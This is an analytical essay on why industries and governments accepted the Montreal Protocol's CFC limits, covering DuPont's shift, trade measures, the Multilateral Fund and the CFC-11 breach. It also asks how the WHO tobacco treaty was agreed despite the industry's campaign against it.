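By March 1988, the EPA was no longer asking for more than the Montreal Protocol required. In December 1987 its administrator, Lee Thomas, had proposed rules to match the treaty's 50% cut, and the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group, praised them, according to *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Los Angeles Times). Thomas first called for a complete phase-out in September 1988, six months after DuPont did (*The Nation*, Los Angeles Times, 1988). The pressure that spring came from Congress, which was considering bills that went beyond the treaty.

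DuPont had also faced the threat of EPA regulation in 1980, and had fought it. One difference by 1986 was that governments were negotiating a treaty that could bind its competitors. Industry estimates in Hansard (1987), the record of the British Parliament, put 1986 production of the main CFCs at 440,000 tonnes in the European Community (the forerunner of the European Union), 300,000 in the United States and 290,000 elsewhere. An American rule would therefore have covered less than a third of the total. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont supported the treaty only with assurances that it would give European producers no advantage.

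CFCs cost a lot to ship relative to their price, so producers mostly sold near their plants, and a European company couldn't easily take DuPont's American customers. Under an American rule, however, that company would have kept its own sales while DuPont lost some. Competition therefore explains why DuPont preferred a treaty to an American rule, but not why it wanted any rule at all or why it announced a phase-out in 1988 without waiting for its rivals.

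Maxwell and Briscoe argue that profit was a major motive. DuPont earned little from CFCs, which were a commodity. Substitutes would require difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars in new plants, so few companies could compete and prices would be high. A company that sold half the tonnage at five times the price would have two and a half times the revenue. Glas, quoted in *Du Pont*, saw "tremendous market potential" in the coming regulation of most of the world's $3 billion in CFC sales.

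But DuPont's spending does not suggest that it was preparing to seize a market. In September 1987 its spokeswoman said it had spent $15 million looking for alternatives to CFCs. Robert Falkner's study of companies' influence on the treaty, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives a much higher figure of about $70 million for the late 1970s alone. The spokeswoman's figure fits better with DuPont's annual spending in the mid-1970s. By Falkner's account, the company committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, after governments had signed the treaty.

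DuPont may still have been motivated by profit despite its low spending, since it made little sense to invest heavily before regulation had created a market for substitutes. The low spending suggests that DuPont saw substitutes as an opportunity it could take up if regulation came. But the company had spent nothing on them in the early 1980s, so its technical position was much the same in 1986 as in 1980, when it opposed new rules. The prospect of selling substitutes therefore can't by itself explain why DuPont dropped its opposition.

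Maxwell and Briscoe disagree with Falkner about DuPont's 1988 decision. They think the company had in effect chosen substitutes in 1986 and was now speeding up. Falkner thinks DuPont had a real choice, because the panel's report was not conclusive and the company could have defended the 50% cut as a reasonable compromise, as most CFC users did. In his account, DuPont saw where the science was heading and moved early to influence how governments designed the phase-out. There was also some competition for credit, and a DuPont vice-president warned his colleagues that other producers would announce their own withdrawal if DuPont didn't.

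They also differ over what the industry gained. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the treaty gave DuPont a way to turn a marginal business into a lucrative one. Falkner calls the outcome second-best for producers, who had fought regulation for over ten years and then lost a profitable niche. The 3% margin suggests that the niche was not very profitable by the 1980s, but Falkner is right that DuPont would probably not have chosen this course without outside pressure. Most likely, the threat of American rules led DuPont to support limits in 1986, and the treaty and the substitutes made doing so affordable. The new science mattered in 1988 partly because it made stricter rules almost certain.

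### Why the European producers held out

European companies faced much less pressure at home. In Britain, spray cans still accounted for over 60% of CFC use in 1988, and ICI had spent tens of millions of pounds expanding production. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1988), Gordon Oakes, the local MP, recalled opening an extension to ICI's Runcorn works only three or four years earlier. ICI stood to lose its new plant and a large aerosol market, while DuPont had already lost its aerosol sales in the United States.

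ICI was also behind on substitutes. Another member, Allan Roberts, said the company was "fighting desperately to catch up with Du Pont". He thought this was because the American government had taken the problem more seriously. Oakes complained that the attack on CFCs had come mainly from the United States. His suspicion had some basis, because the leading American producer stood to gain if customers had to switch.

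European governments favoured controls that would suit their own producers. In a paper on the draft treaty, the European Community (EC, 1985) objected to letting each country choose among several kinds of control, because a country that limited only its use of CFCs could still make unlimited amounts for export. The EC's own policy was to freeze production capacity, which still allowed companies to produce more at existing plants. In *Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1986), the EC's negotiators accepted that global controls should be stricter but wanted to introduce them in stages. European producers reluctantly agreed to a limit on output, provided it left room for some growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

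Roberts accused British ministers of weakening the EC's position. The minister responsible, Colin Moynihan, denied that Britain had sought smaller cuts. But when Roberts asked whether Britain had wanted to delay the treaty until it had 90% ratification, which would have given the Soviet Union a veto, Moynihan confirmed that this had been "the thrust of discussions". A week after DuPont announced its phase-out, Moynihan told Parliament that he had no plans to discuss one with ICI (Hansard, 1988).

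German producers were the first to drop their resistance. In December 1988 a parliamentary commission called for a 95% cut in CFCs, and Hoechst, the country's largest producer, declared its support for an eventual phase-out. By April 1989 Hoechst had set a target of 1995. CFCs brought in only 0.5% of its turnover, and Greenpeace was already campaigning against the company. Hoechst and Solvay, the other German producer, urged their government to seek the same cuts across Europe so that competitors would face them too. By June 1990 the EC was proposing to end CFCs by 1997 if possible (Hansard 1990), though DuPont doubted that this could be done.

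### Who lost, and where DuPont's plans went wrong

Small producers, especially those in developing countries, lost the most because they couldn't afford to develop and make CFC substitutes. Large companies pooled their toxicity tests but generally kept their manufacturing methods to themselves. When governments revised the treaty in London in 1990, they promised to help developing countries obtain the technology but rejected compulsory licensing, which would have forced the large companies to share it.

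Owners of old equipment also bore some of the cost of the phase-out. American car makers pointed out that 140 million cars would need CFCs to keep their air conditioning working. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, the year the car makers planned to start introducing systems that used HFC-134a. The American government had pressed for a fast phase-out, but it had to ask DuPont to keep making CFCs for another year.

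These losers did little to stop the treaty. Most industries that used CFCs took no active part in the controversy until after the signing, and Falkner adds that they were too varied to coordinate. Many had left the lobbying to the Alliance, whose most powerful member wanted a treaty. Car owners bore the cost several years later, through larger repair bills.

DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Legal limits on supply raise a product's price and give its producers a windfall, and Congress taxed CFCs to capture some of it. Electronics firms had been DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC customers, but many switched to methods that needed none of its chemicals. World consumption of CFC-113, the solvent they had used, fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

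Companies on both sides of the Atlantic wanted rules that favoured the chemicals they had chosen to make. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, which still harm the ozone layer somewhat. It warned Congress that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in them. In 1990 Congress limited them anyway and included an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used. That year's revision of the treaty was more favourable to DuPont, setting only a voluntary date of 2040 for ending HCFC use. ICI had concentrated on HFCs, and European governments other than France soon began to press for earlier limits on HCFCs.

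### When does a company break ranks?

DuPont was the largest producer and supported a limit a year before governments agreed on the treaty, so it meets most of the definition of industry defection. It is less clear whether DuPont broke with the whole industry. Falkner writes that it single-handedly destroyed a united front, but Maxwell and Briscoe report that it first won over the CFC users in the Alliance and waited for the Alliance to announce its own change of position. On that evidence, the split in 1986 was mainly between American and European companies. The split was also only over a cap, so defection helps explain why there was a treaty but not why the treaty required a 50% cut. DuPont made a clearer break in 1988, when it called for a phase-out two years before governments agreed to one.

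The INSEAD business school case study *DuPont's Choice* (2026) asks why DuPont did not act in the early 1970s. Comparing the producers' positions over time suggests an answer.

| Producer and date | Was a strict rule likely at home? | Did it have a substitute to sell? | Would the rule bind competitors? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, 1975–78 (aerosols) | Yes | No; customers could use pumps and other propellants | Mostly not | Opposed |
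| DuPont, 1980 | Possibly; the EPA had proposed one | Candidates too costly to compete with CFCs | No | Opposed |
| DuPont, 1986 | Yes | Much the same candidates | Yes, through a treaty | Supported a cap |
| ICI and Atochem, 1986–87 | No | Candidates, but ICI was behind DuPont | Yes | Resisted |
| Hoechst, 1988–89 | Yes | Yes, in development | Yes, and it sought equal cuts across Europe | Supported a phase-out |

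The producers supported limits only when they expected strict domestic regulation, had a substitute to sell and could expect competitors to face the same restriction. The European companies' response shows that a treaty binding all producers was not enough without domestic pressure. DuPont's position in 1980 suggests that domestic pressure alone was not enough either, although the threat of regulation was weaker then than in 1986.

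A substitute can make a prohibition practical, but it gives existing producers a reason to support the prohibition only if they can sell the substitute themselves. DuPont opposed the aerosol ban even though cheap alternatives existed, because other companies would sell most of them.

This comparison covers too few companies to prove that all three conditions are necessary. DuPont and Hoechst also had relatively little to lose, since CFCs were a tiny share of each company's sales. Their cases don't show what a company would do if the product under threat were its main source of income.

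## What stopped other countries and firms from undercutting the CFC limits?

Governments, like DuPont and Hoechst, worried that rivals who stayed free of limits could take business from those who accepted them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that CFCs do the same damage to the ozone layer wherever people release them. A state that stays outside a treaty therefore benefits from other countries' cuts without paying for them.

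A country outside the agreement can also cancel part of that benefit. Producers may move plants there, and customers may buy refrigerators made there. Falling demand among members also lowers the price of CFCs, so outsiders use more. Economists call this leakage. If members cut 100,000 tonnes and outsiders add 60,000, the members' companies lose 100,000 tonnes of business, but the world total falls by only 40,000.

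Countries had a reason to raise CFC output before there was a treaty, because those with higher output in 1986, the base year for the cuts, kept larger allowances. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, treated the United States and the rest of the world as two competing producers and found evidence that the prospect of a treaty had raised world CFC output. Because their model groups all the other countries together, it can't show which of them were responsible.

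### Nobody had to go first

The Protocol could take effect only after countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so a government could ratify early without fear of having to make cuts alone. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's list of ratifications shows that the United States ratified in April 1988 and Japan in September. The European Community and seven of its members followed on 16 December, about two weeks before the Protocol could first take effect. They had another reason to ratify together, because they could meet their consumption limits jointly only if every member state joined.

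A rich country gained no extra time by delaying, since late joiners immediately had to meet whatever limits then applied to the founders. But the treaty could take effect even if states with up to a third of world consumption stayed out.

### Trade with outsiders

Article 4 made staying out expensive. Its main measures took effect in stages.

| Date | Rule for members | Consequence for an outsider |
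|---|---|---|
| From 1990 | Ban imports of CFCs and halons from outsiders | Its chemical companies lose customers in member states |
| From 1993 | Developing-country members stop exporting CFCs to outsiders; other members' exports to outsiders count against their own limits | CFCs become harder to buy |
| Around 1993 | Ban imports of listed products containing CFCs, unless a member has objected to the list | Makers of goods such as refrigerators lose export markets |
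| By 1994 | Decide whether a ban on products made with CFCs, but not containing them, is feasible | Makers of electronics risk losing theirs |

The rule on members' exports depends on how the Protocol defines consumption, which is production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported none and exported 30 had a consumption of 70. From 1993, exports to non-members were no longer subtracted, so a member that sold 30 tonnes to a non-member had to use 30 tonnes less at home to stay within its limit.

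Members also agreed not to give new subsidies, aid or credits for exporting CFC plants to non-members, which made it harder for production to move. A non-member that fully complied with the limits and reported its data could avoid the import bans.

The last measure in the table was only a threat. A circuit board washed in CFC-113 contains no CFC by the time it reaches customs, so an inspector can hardly tell whether CFCs were used to make it. When governments later added chemicals to the treaty, they also added matching import bans, as the United Nations Environment Programme's current text of *Article 4* shows.

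### Barrett's tipping point

States can withdraw from a treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing: each member must do better by staying in than by leaving. Scott Barrett, whose 1994 model was pessimistic about such treaties, later argued that trade measures had made the Montreal Protocol self-enforcing. Once most of a country's trading partners have joined, it loses more in trade by staying out than it saves by avoiding the limits. The threat to restrict trade is also believable, because carrying it out protects the sales of members' own companies.

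An invented country would pay $50 million a year to comply, and its own cuts would bring its people $10 million a year in health benefits, so joining would cost it a net $40 million a year. Without trade measures, it stays out however many others join. If trade measures cost an outsider $1 million a year for every country inside the treaty, it still stays out when there are 20 members. When there are 41, staying out costs more than joining, so it joins, which raises the cost of staying out for the next country. If all countries are alike, the treaty is stable both with no members and with every country as a member. The threshold for entry into force helps countries reach full membership, because none of them has to bear the cost of joining while membership is small.

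Barrett found a similar tipping point in treaties that require countries to adopt a new technology. Narita and Wagner (2017), in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*, give the cost to each adopter as

cost = (*c*/*N*) × (*N* − *n*),

where *N* is the number of countries, *n* is the number of others that have adopted the technology, and *c* is the cost of adopting it alone. With 100 countries and a *c* of $50 million, the first adopter pays $50 million and the last pays $500,000. They suggest that CFC substitutes may have worked in this way, since DuPont and other producers would want every country in the treaty once the market for substitutes was large. But when some countries can adopt only later, Narita and Wagner find that the treaty may succeed or fail depending on what the early adopters expect the others to do.

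Ratification dates alone are weak evidence for a tipping point. Governments might join in quick succession because each one's decision affected the others, or because they had all read the same alarming science. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, separates these explanations statistically. In his model, each government decides in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership rises over time. He uses the dates to estimate whether one government's joining made others more eager to follow, as Barrett's account requires, or more inclined to wait and benefit from its efforts.

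Other research offers indirect support. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) finds that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of amendments to the Protocol. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* finds that, among 647 environmental agreements, those with provisions restricting economic activities tend to gain more amendments. Both results are correlations, and governments that intend to strengthen a treaty may be more likely to include trade restrictions in it.

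For rich countries, the trade measures may not have been decisive. A country that gains from cutting CFCs even if others don't cut theirs has little need to be threatened with trade restrictions. Roger Figuerola (2022), in *Essays on the Economics of Competition and Innovation under Environmental Regulation*, studied which European patents their owners kept renewing. He reads the results as support for another of Barrett's claims, that the Protocol's benefits exceeded its costs, but warns that his sample is small.

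### Why India and China held out

Developing countries had caused little of the damage and expected to need far more refrigerators. Article 5 let them delay cuts for ten years, during which they could use up to 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person each year. China, with 1.1 billion people, could have used 330,000 tonnes a year, more than American output in 1986. After the delay, a country's cuts would start from its average use in 1995–97 or from the 0.3 kilogram limit, whichever was lower, so using more in those years could increase its later allowance.

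Neither China nor India signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* (Talbot, 1992) explains that both had invested heavily in CFCs. China had put money into 12 CFC plants when fewer than one in ten Chinese families owned a refrigerator, and India's CFC use was growing by 30% a year. CFC-11 had cost $0.50 a pound in 1987, while forecasters expected HFC-134a, a CFC substitute, to cost $3 a pound in 1994. Factories would also need new equipment. The protocol's ten-year delay for developing countries postponed these costs but provided no money to cover them.

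The trade measures probably worried China and India less than small countries, because both made their own CFCs and had huge markets at home. They could also threaten to increase production. By one estimate Talbot cites, annual CFC production would more than double if China, India, Brazil and Indonesia joined and made full use of the delay. Rich countries therefore needed them to join and to switch to substitutes well before the treaty required it.

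China's environment commissioner said in 1989 that his country would not take part without support. The European Community agreed to pay, but the United States at first wanted to use existing money and bodies such as the World Bank, because it feared that a new fund would oblige it to pay for other problems, above all global warming. The White House gave way under European pressure in June 1990, and the agreement reached in London that month states that the fund sets no precedent.

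The Multilateral Fund started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, complained that her country's $40 million share would not cover a conversion that might cost $600 million. The United States contributed at most $60 million, about 2% of what it expected to collect from its tax on CFCs.

China and India wanted guaranteed access to the substitutes for CFCs, but got less. India objected that a promise to take "every practical step" guaranteed nothing. Industrial countries would not make their companies share patents, but they agreed that developing countries could appeal if they did not receive the technology. Western companies also offered joint ventures in India, though DuPont would take part only if it was paid and kept control of the technology and safety standards. China joined the Montreal Protocol in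 1991 and India in 1992.

*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis, concludes that developing countries could have bargained for more money and that the ten-year delay made the agreement less stable. One danger is that a country could trade openly for ten years and then leave when its own cuts came due. The Protocol partly guards against this by allowing a developing country to give notice of withdrawal only after four years under the limits.

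The earlier example of an invented country shows how the delay and the Fund work alongside trade measures. At 5% interest, a cost that starts in ten years is worth about 61% of the same cost starting now. In the last row, the Fund pays half of the $50 million.

| What the treaty offers | Net cost of joining, in millions of dollars a year | Members needed before the country joins |
|---|---|---|
| Limits only | 40 | It never joins |
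| Limits and trade measures | 40 | 41 |
| The same, with a ten-year delay | 25 | 25 |
| The same, with half the cost paid | 9 | 10 |

If a fund paid the full $50 million, the country would be better off inside the treaty even if no other country joined. Rich countries came close to this in London when they promised to cover developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying. By November 2023, contributions to the Fund had reached $5 billion, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), and the budget for 2024–26 was nearly $1 billion. Donors and recipients each have seven seats on the Fund's governing committee, and decisions need a majority of each group.

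### From a 50% cut to a phase-out

The 1987 limits were too weak to repair the ozone layer. Talbot reports a forecast that chlorine in the atmosphere would triple from about 3 parts per billion to 9 by 2050, even if every country did slightly more than the treaty required. The Antarctic hole would disappear only if chlorine fell to about 2 parts per billion.

In London, governments agreed to cut CFCs by 50% by 1995, 85% by 1997 and 100% by 2000, with ten more years for developing countries. The European Community had wanted to end CFCs by 1997, while the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union wanted more time to be sure of safe substitutes. Twelve European countries and Canada separately promised to meet the 1997 date.

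Companies could also undercut the limits by switching to harmful chemicals that the treaty didn't list. Carbon tetrachloride, a cleaning solvent, does more damage than any of the five CFCs and cost $0.25 a pound, while a substitute could cost $1. Methyl chloroform, another solvent, already accounted for about 15% of the chlorine in the atmosphere. The London agreement set end dates of 2000 for carbon tetrachloride and 2005 for methyl chloroform.

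In Copenhagen in 1992, governments moved the CFC phase-out in industrial countries forward to 1996. The United Nations handbook on the Protocol records that the Copenhagen adjustments bound all Parties from September 1993. But adding new chemicals required an amendment, which bound only the states that ratified it. Dugoua (2021) notes that world production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade. Every country has since joined the Protocol.

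### The CFC-11 breach

Trade measures put pressure on governments outside the treaty, but the main known breach occurred in a member state. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although the ban had covered every country since 2010. According to atmospheric measurements, a large part of the increase came from eastern China, and the Environmental Investigation Agency traced emissions to illegal production and use there. The Chinese government took action against offenders, and emissions then fell.

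The Protocol's procedures are poorly suited to finding secret production. Governments report their own figures, and the Stimson Center notes problems with checking them. A committee of ten Parties names countries that miss their targets and helps them catch up. That works for a government that wants to comply but lacks the means, but a government can't report a factory it doesn't know about. In this case scientists found the breach by measuring CFC-11 in the air, which was possible because the gas has no large natural source, mixes through the atmosphere and stays there for decades.

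The ozone layer is recovering slowly. A 2022 assessment by more than 200 scientists projected that it would recover by about the middle of the century, though the Antarctic hole may last until around 2066. The most common CFCs survive in the atmosphere for 75 to 185 years, so much of what factories made before the treaty is still there. Old foam and equipment also leak CFCs, and the treaty's limits on production and trade don't cover these leaks.

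## How was a tobacco treaty agreed without a substitute for the cigarette?

DuPont could give up CFCs because it had other chemicals to sell in their place. But when governments adopted the FCTC in 2003, there was no other nicotine product that many smokers would take instead of cigarettes. Cigarette companies were also few, rich and practised at fighting health laws. Tobacco is therefore a hard case for the view that an industry loses only if it has a substitute or if one of its own members stops siding with the others.

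Countries could agree the treaty without a substitute for the cigarette partly because it leaves cigarettes on sale, so smokers don't need one. Tobacco companies still fought the treaty with methods that had often worked against national laws, but they failed to stop it.

### Many resources, few votes

Tobacco companies had been developing alternatives to the cigarette since the 1960s. RJ Reynolds sold Premier and Eclipse, and Philip Morris sold Accord and HeatBar. According to *Heated tobacco products*, a study of the industry's newer devices, customers rated these earlier products poorly and the companies withdrew them. The companies may also have held back for legal reasons, because advertising a new product as safer would have meant admitting that cigarettes were dangerous. Doctors could offer nicotine gum and patches, but these were treatments for people trying to quit rather than substitutes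 for the cigarette.

The industry was well placed to pay for a campaign. *The FCTC Turns 10* describes it as highly concentrated, with Philip Morris, British American Tobacco (BAT), Japan Tobacco International and China's state monopoly among the leaders. The international companies' wealth far exceeds the size of many poorer countries' economies.

The companies had fewer allies among governments. *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, a study of the industry's internal documents, reports that BAT repeatedly named Germany, Spain, Turkey and Russia as "key countries". The companies also cultivated the United States, Japan, China and Malawi. But the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, could adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote. If all 192 members had voted, opponents would have needed 65 votes to block it.

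These governments also could not stop the treaty by staying out, because it took effect once any 40 states had ratified it. A consumption threshold like the Montreal Protocol's would have given China and a few other large markets something close to a veto.

The losers were therefore powerful companies that could count on few of the votes that matter for the second condition. In practice, the negotiators wanted consensus, so a handful of governments could weaken a text they couldn't have defeated in a vote.

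### What the companies planned

Lawsuits in the United States forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* draws on 84 documents from BAT but only 28 from Philip Morris and seven from other companies, so BAT's plans are better known than its rivals'. Such documents are good evidence of what a company intended but weaker evidence of what it achieved, because an employee who reports a success to head office may be claiming credit for something that would have happened anyway.

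Philip Morris was slow to take the treaty seriously. In September 1997, one of its vice-presidents told colleagues that the company had not given WHO's anti-tobacco work a high priority. That December it received two papers from Mongoven, Biscoe and Duchin, a consultancy that monitored activist groups for corporate clients. The consultants thought the company could not realistically derail the treaty but could influence its text. They advised Philip Morris to get sympathetic organisations accredited to the negotiations and to build coalitions with governments that had tobacco interests.

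The consultants also sorted governments into those likely to lead, those likely to support the treaty, those that might swing either way, and those likely to block or weaken it. They noted that a proposal could help many developing countries while seriously harming others, and that settling such disputes was slow and "often embittering". The industry tried to exploit these divisions. Roger Bate, an economist with long-standing ties to tobacco companies, proposed bringing together malaria researchers to set poor countries against rich ones over health priorities.

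BAT staff, by contrast, believed that outsiders demanded regulation because they thought the industry couldn't regulate itself, so the company set out to show that it could. From 1999 to 2001, BAT, Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco International worked on a worldwide voluntary code called Project Cerberus. They planned to focus on preventing youth smoking and to have an independent body audit their compliance. Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz (2008) report in *Project Cerberus* that the code had no independent audit body when the companies announced it in September 2001. Its absence left governments with little reason to accept the code in place of a treaty.

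The companies also tried to move the argument out of health ministries by encouraging economic, trade and justice ministries to take part, and they thought this had worked in Britain, Germany and Japan. To persuade trade officials, BAT hired a public affairs firm to draft short briefings claiming that the treaty would "contravene articles X, Y and Z of the WTO" (World Trade Organization). The placeholder letters suggest that BAT had chosen its conclusion before anyone had identified the articles. In 2002, WHO and the WTO jointly reported that none of the proposed measures was inherently inconsistent with trade rules. BAT also continued to question WHO's power to negotiate the treaty after two legal analyses it had commissioned acknowledged that power.

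Farmers who opposed the treaty drew more sympathy than manufacturers did. Tobacco companies had created the International Tobacco Growers' Association, and Philip Morris, BAT and Imperial Tobacco funded it. The association warned that the treaty would harm farms, families and national economies. In 1999 a BAT manager wrote that the association was supposed to work for the company "at extreme arms length", while BAT stayed in its "driver's seat". One plan was for the association to persuade governments to demand a study of the treaty's economic effects, which would also delay the negotiations.

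Some of this work had results. When WHO presented its proposal to the UN Economic and Social Council in July 1999, tobacco-growing countries resisted it, and WHO then had to consider the economic consequences. In Argentina, after local companies lobbied, two resolutions ruled out any treaty that would regulate tobacco production and consumption there. Argentina signed the FCTC in September 2003 but had not ratified it when *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* appeared in 2012.

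### Did Philip Morris break ranks?

Philip Morris publicly presented itself as broadly sympathetic to the treaty and spoke of "common ground" with WHO. The other companies remained firmly opposed, which brought them into conflict with Philip Morris. Its position superficially resembles DuPont's support for a cap on CFCs in 1986.

Philip Morris privately looked for outsiders who could "be more aggressive in opposing" the treaty than it could be itself. It asked its lawyers to find conflicts with trade rules and welcomed Bate's ideas for dividing the treaty's supporters. Its consultants listed countries likely to vote against framework conventions and prepared a briefing paper for the industry's allies. The company also joined Project Cerberus.

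This falls short of industry defection. A company that welcomes regulation in general terms commits itself to very little, and the voluntary code was meant to make a binding treaty unnecessary.

Philip Morris may well have wanted some rules, as its public position suggested. It faced heavy litigation in the United States, and in 1997 it had been prepared to accept weak regulation there as part of a settlement that would end the lawsuits. A company with a leading brand may also gain from limits on advertising, since rivals then find it harder to attract its customers. But Philip Morris wanted the rules to be mild, and its private campaign aimed to keep them that way.

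The tobacco treaty's supporters also had less need of a defector from industry than supporters of the ozone treaty did. DuPont's support mattered partly because, as the largest producer of CFCs, it knew whether industry could replace them, while governments did not. Governments clearly could ban tobacco billboards or require larger warnings on packs, and the companies only had to comply.

### Health officials in charge

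The treaty began inside WHO, whose constitution had always allowed its member states to adopt treaties, although they had never done so. In 1996 the World Health Assembly chose to model it on environmental agreements, with a general convention first and detailed protocols later. Burci (2020), in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, calls this a compromise, since the treaty would be legally binding but states with large tobacco interests wouldn't have to accept strict duties at once. Gro Harlem Brundtland, who became WHO's director-general in 1998, made tobacco one of her main causes.

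About 170 states took part in six negotiating sessions between October 2000 and February 2003. Most delegates came from health ministries, which are responsible for treating lung cancer and have no tobacco farms or factories to protect. This made it harder for the industry to block the treaty, so the companies tried to involve trade and finance officials.

But the arrangement nearly failed. Health officials had little experience of treaties and were reluctant to weaken provisions they considered essential. Other delegations took advantage of this to introduce weak counterproposals, while the African and European groups arrived with fixed positions. After four sessions the delegates had agreed on almost nothing. The chairman then produced his own text in June 2002, and delegates negotiated over it in the last two sessions. Health ministries had kept the negotiations going, but concessions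 were needed to finish the treaty.

Campaign groups helped the health officials. Many belonged to the Framework Convention Alliance, a coalition that published a bulletin at the negotiating sessions. Philip Morris's consultants thought such groups were powerful because they supplied expertise that officials lacked and so shaped the first drafts. The consultants sold surveillance of activists, so they had a reason to exaggerate the threat, but their account is plausible for delegations with few specialists. *Redressing the Corporate Cultivation of Consumption* attributes influence to both campaigners and coalitions of governments inside WHO, and their effects are hard to separate.

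Olson's theory would predict little help from the public, but medical and health organisations already had staff, money and members. They could take up the treaty without first organising the people it would benefit.

The companies, by contrast, had no seat in the negotiations, and WHO refused to admit the growers' association as an observer, so the companies had to rely on intermediaries. The International Organization for Standardization, which sets technical standards, sent a former Imperial Tobacco employee to the sessions, and the companies valued him as a source of information.

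The internal documents made it easier to keep the industry out of the treaty negotiations. Until the 1990s, governments commonly treated tobacco companies as legitimate participants in health policy. The documents showed that the companies had lied about nicotine addiction and paid scientists to cast doubt on the harm from smoking. *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens to Understand, Expose and Counter* argues that this exposure helped to bring about the treaty. *Trust Us*, by the anti-smoking group ASH, used the industry's history to argue that it should have no part in the negotiations, despite its claims to have changed.

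### Would less smoking make a country poorer?

In 1999 the World Bank answered the companies' economic argument with a report, *Curbing the Epidemic*, which concluded that fears of economic harm were largely unfounded and that most countries would benefit from tobacco control. Because the Bank lends to governments for development, the report carried weight with the finance ministries that the industry was trying to win over. The companies hired academics to dispute it.

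The report pointed to measures that would both reduce smoking and raise government revenue. A higher tax can do both because many smokers keep buying when the price goes up. Suppose a country sells 100 million packs a year at $4 each, including $2 in tax, so the government collects $200 million. It then raises the tax by 40 cents, which increases the price by 10%. If manufacturers lose 5% of their sales as a result, the government collects $2.40 on each of 95 million packs, or $228 million. Fewer people smoke, and the government has $28 million more to spend.

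People who stop smoking spend the money on something else, and other workers supply it, which limits the job losses in a typical economy. This doesn't hold for an economy that depends on exporting tobacco leaf, because if foreigners smoke less and buy more shoes, the extra work may go to another country. *Influence of the WHO framework convention on tobacco control on tobacco legislation* reviewed the policies of Cameroon, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Togo. Malawi was the only one of the six that had not joined the treaty.

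Some tobacco-growing developing countries wanted guaranteed financial support before they would take part. Rich countries refused because they feared having to pay what could amount to farm subsidies. Negotiators dealt with the growers' concerns more cheaply, by agreeing early to concentrate on reducing demand. Demand for tobacco leaf falls slowly, if at all, so farmers have years to change crops. A treaty that ordered farmers to stop growing tobacco would have needed something like the fund that helped China and India give up CFCs.

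### The price of agreement

Health officials had wanted every country to ban tobacco advertising completely, but they gave this up in the final sessions to satisfy several important states. The article on taxes became largely an appeal to governments. An article on making companies pay for the harm they had caused began as an attempt to repeat the success of American lawsuits, but became a request that governments share information and give one another legal help.

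Many countries also wanted the treaty to state that health takes priority over trade. Russia and Turkey were among those that refused. The final text encourages Parties to go beyond its requirements, provided they comply with international law, including trade law. The treaty also has no compulsory procedure for settling disputes. Burci thinks this was probably deliberate, since it would steer challenges towards trade and investment tribunals, where exporters and investors could hope for a more sympathetic hearing.

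So far, governments have fared better in court than health officials feared. *The impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Zhou, Liberman and Ricafort, 2018) examined 96 court decisions on challenges to tobacco laws. The courts cited the treaty in 45 of them. Governments won most of the cases, but they also won most of those in which the courts didn't mention the treaty. The totals therefore can't show that the treaty changed the outcomes, although it may have done so in particular cases.

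Supporters of a strong text did win one important argument, over whether countries could file reservations. The United States said it would be practically impossible to get the treaty approved at home without them. The treaty forbids them because other governments thought they had already made enough compromises in the articles themselves. The United States has not ratified the treaty, and Mackey, Liang and colleagues were still urging it to do so in *Call to Action* (2014), more than a decade after the text was agreed.

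The tobacco treaty survived without the United States, which the Montreal Protocol might not have done. A country that reduces smoking gets most of the health benefit itself, even if its neighbours do nothing. It therefore has less reason to wait for others, and the treaty doesn't need trade measures to punish countries that stay out. By January 2020 the treaty had 181 Parties, including most of the countries that make and export tobacco.

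Governments could have done nearly everything in the treaty alone, but Burci gives two reasons why they still wanted one. Companies find it harder to argue down internationally agreed standards country by country, and a health minister who can point to a legal obligation is in a stronger position when asking colleagues for money and support.

### Keeping companies away from health policy

Article 5.3 requires Parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests", in accordance with national law. Burci considers the article a political statement that the whole industry is illegitimate, and it keeps companies from having a direct say in how the treaty develops. In 2008, governments adopted guidelines on the article, which recommend that officials deal with tobacco companies only when necessary, and openly.

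Under the ozone treaty, governments relied on chemical companies to tell them what was feasible and to invent substitutes for CFCs. Governments didn't need anything from tobacco companies, so they could exclude them.

Excluding the tobacco companies became awkward when the treaty's Parties needed their help. In 2012 the Parties adopted a protocol against cigarette smuggling, which includes a system for tracking packs from the factory onwards. It was supposed to be an easy protocol to agree, but negotiations took almost four years, partly because it was hard to design a tracking system without the manufacturers' cooperation. In January 2020 it had 58 Parties and was still the treaty's only protocol.

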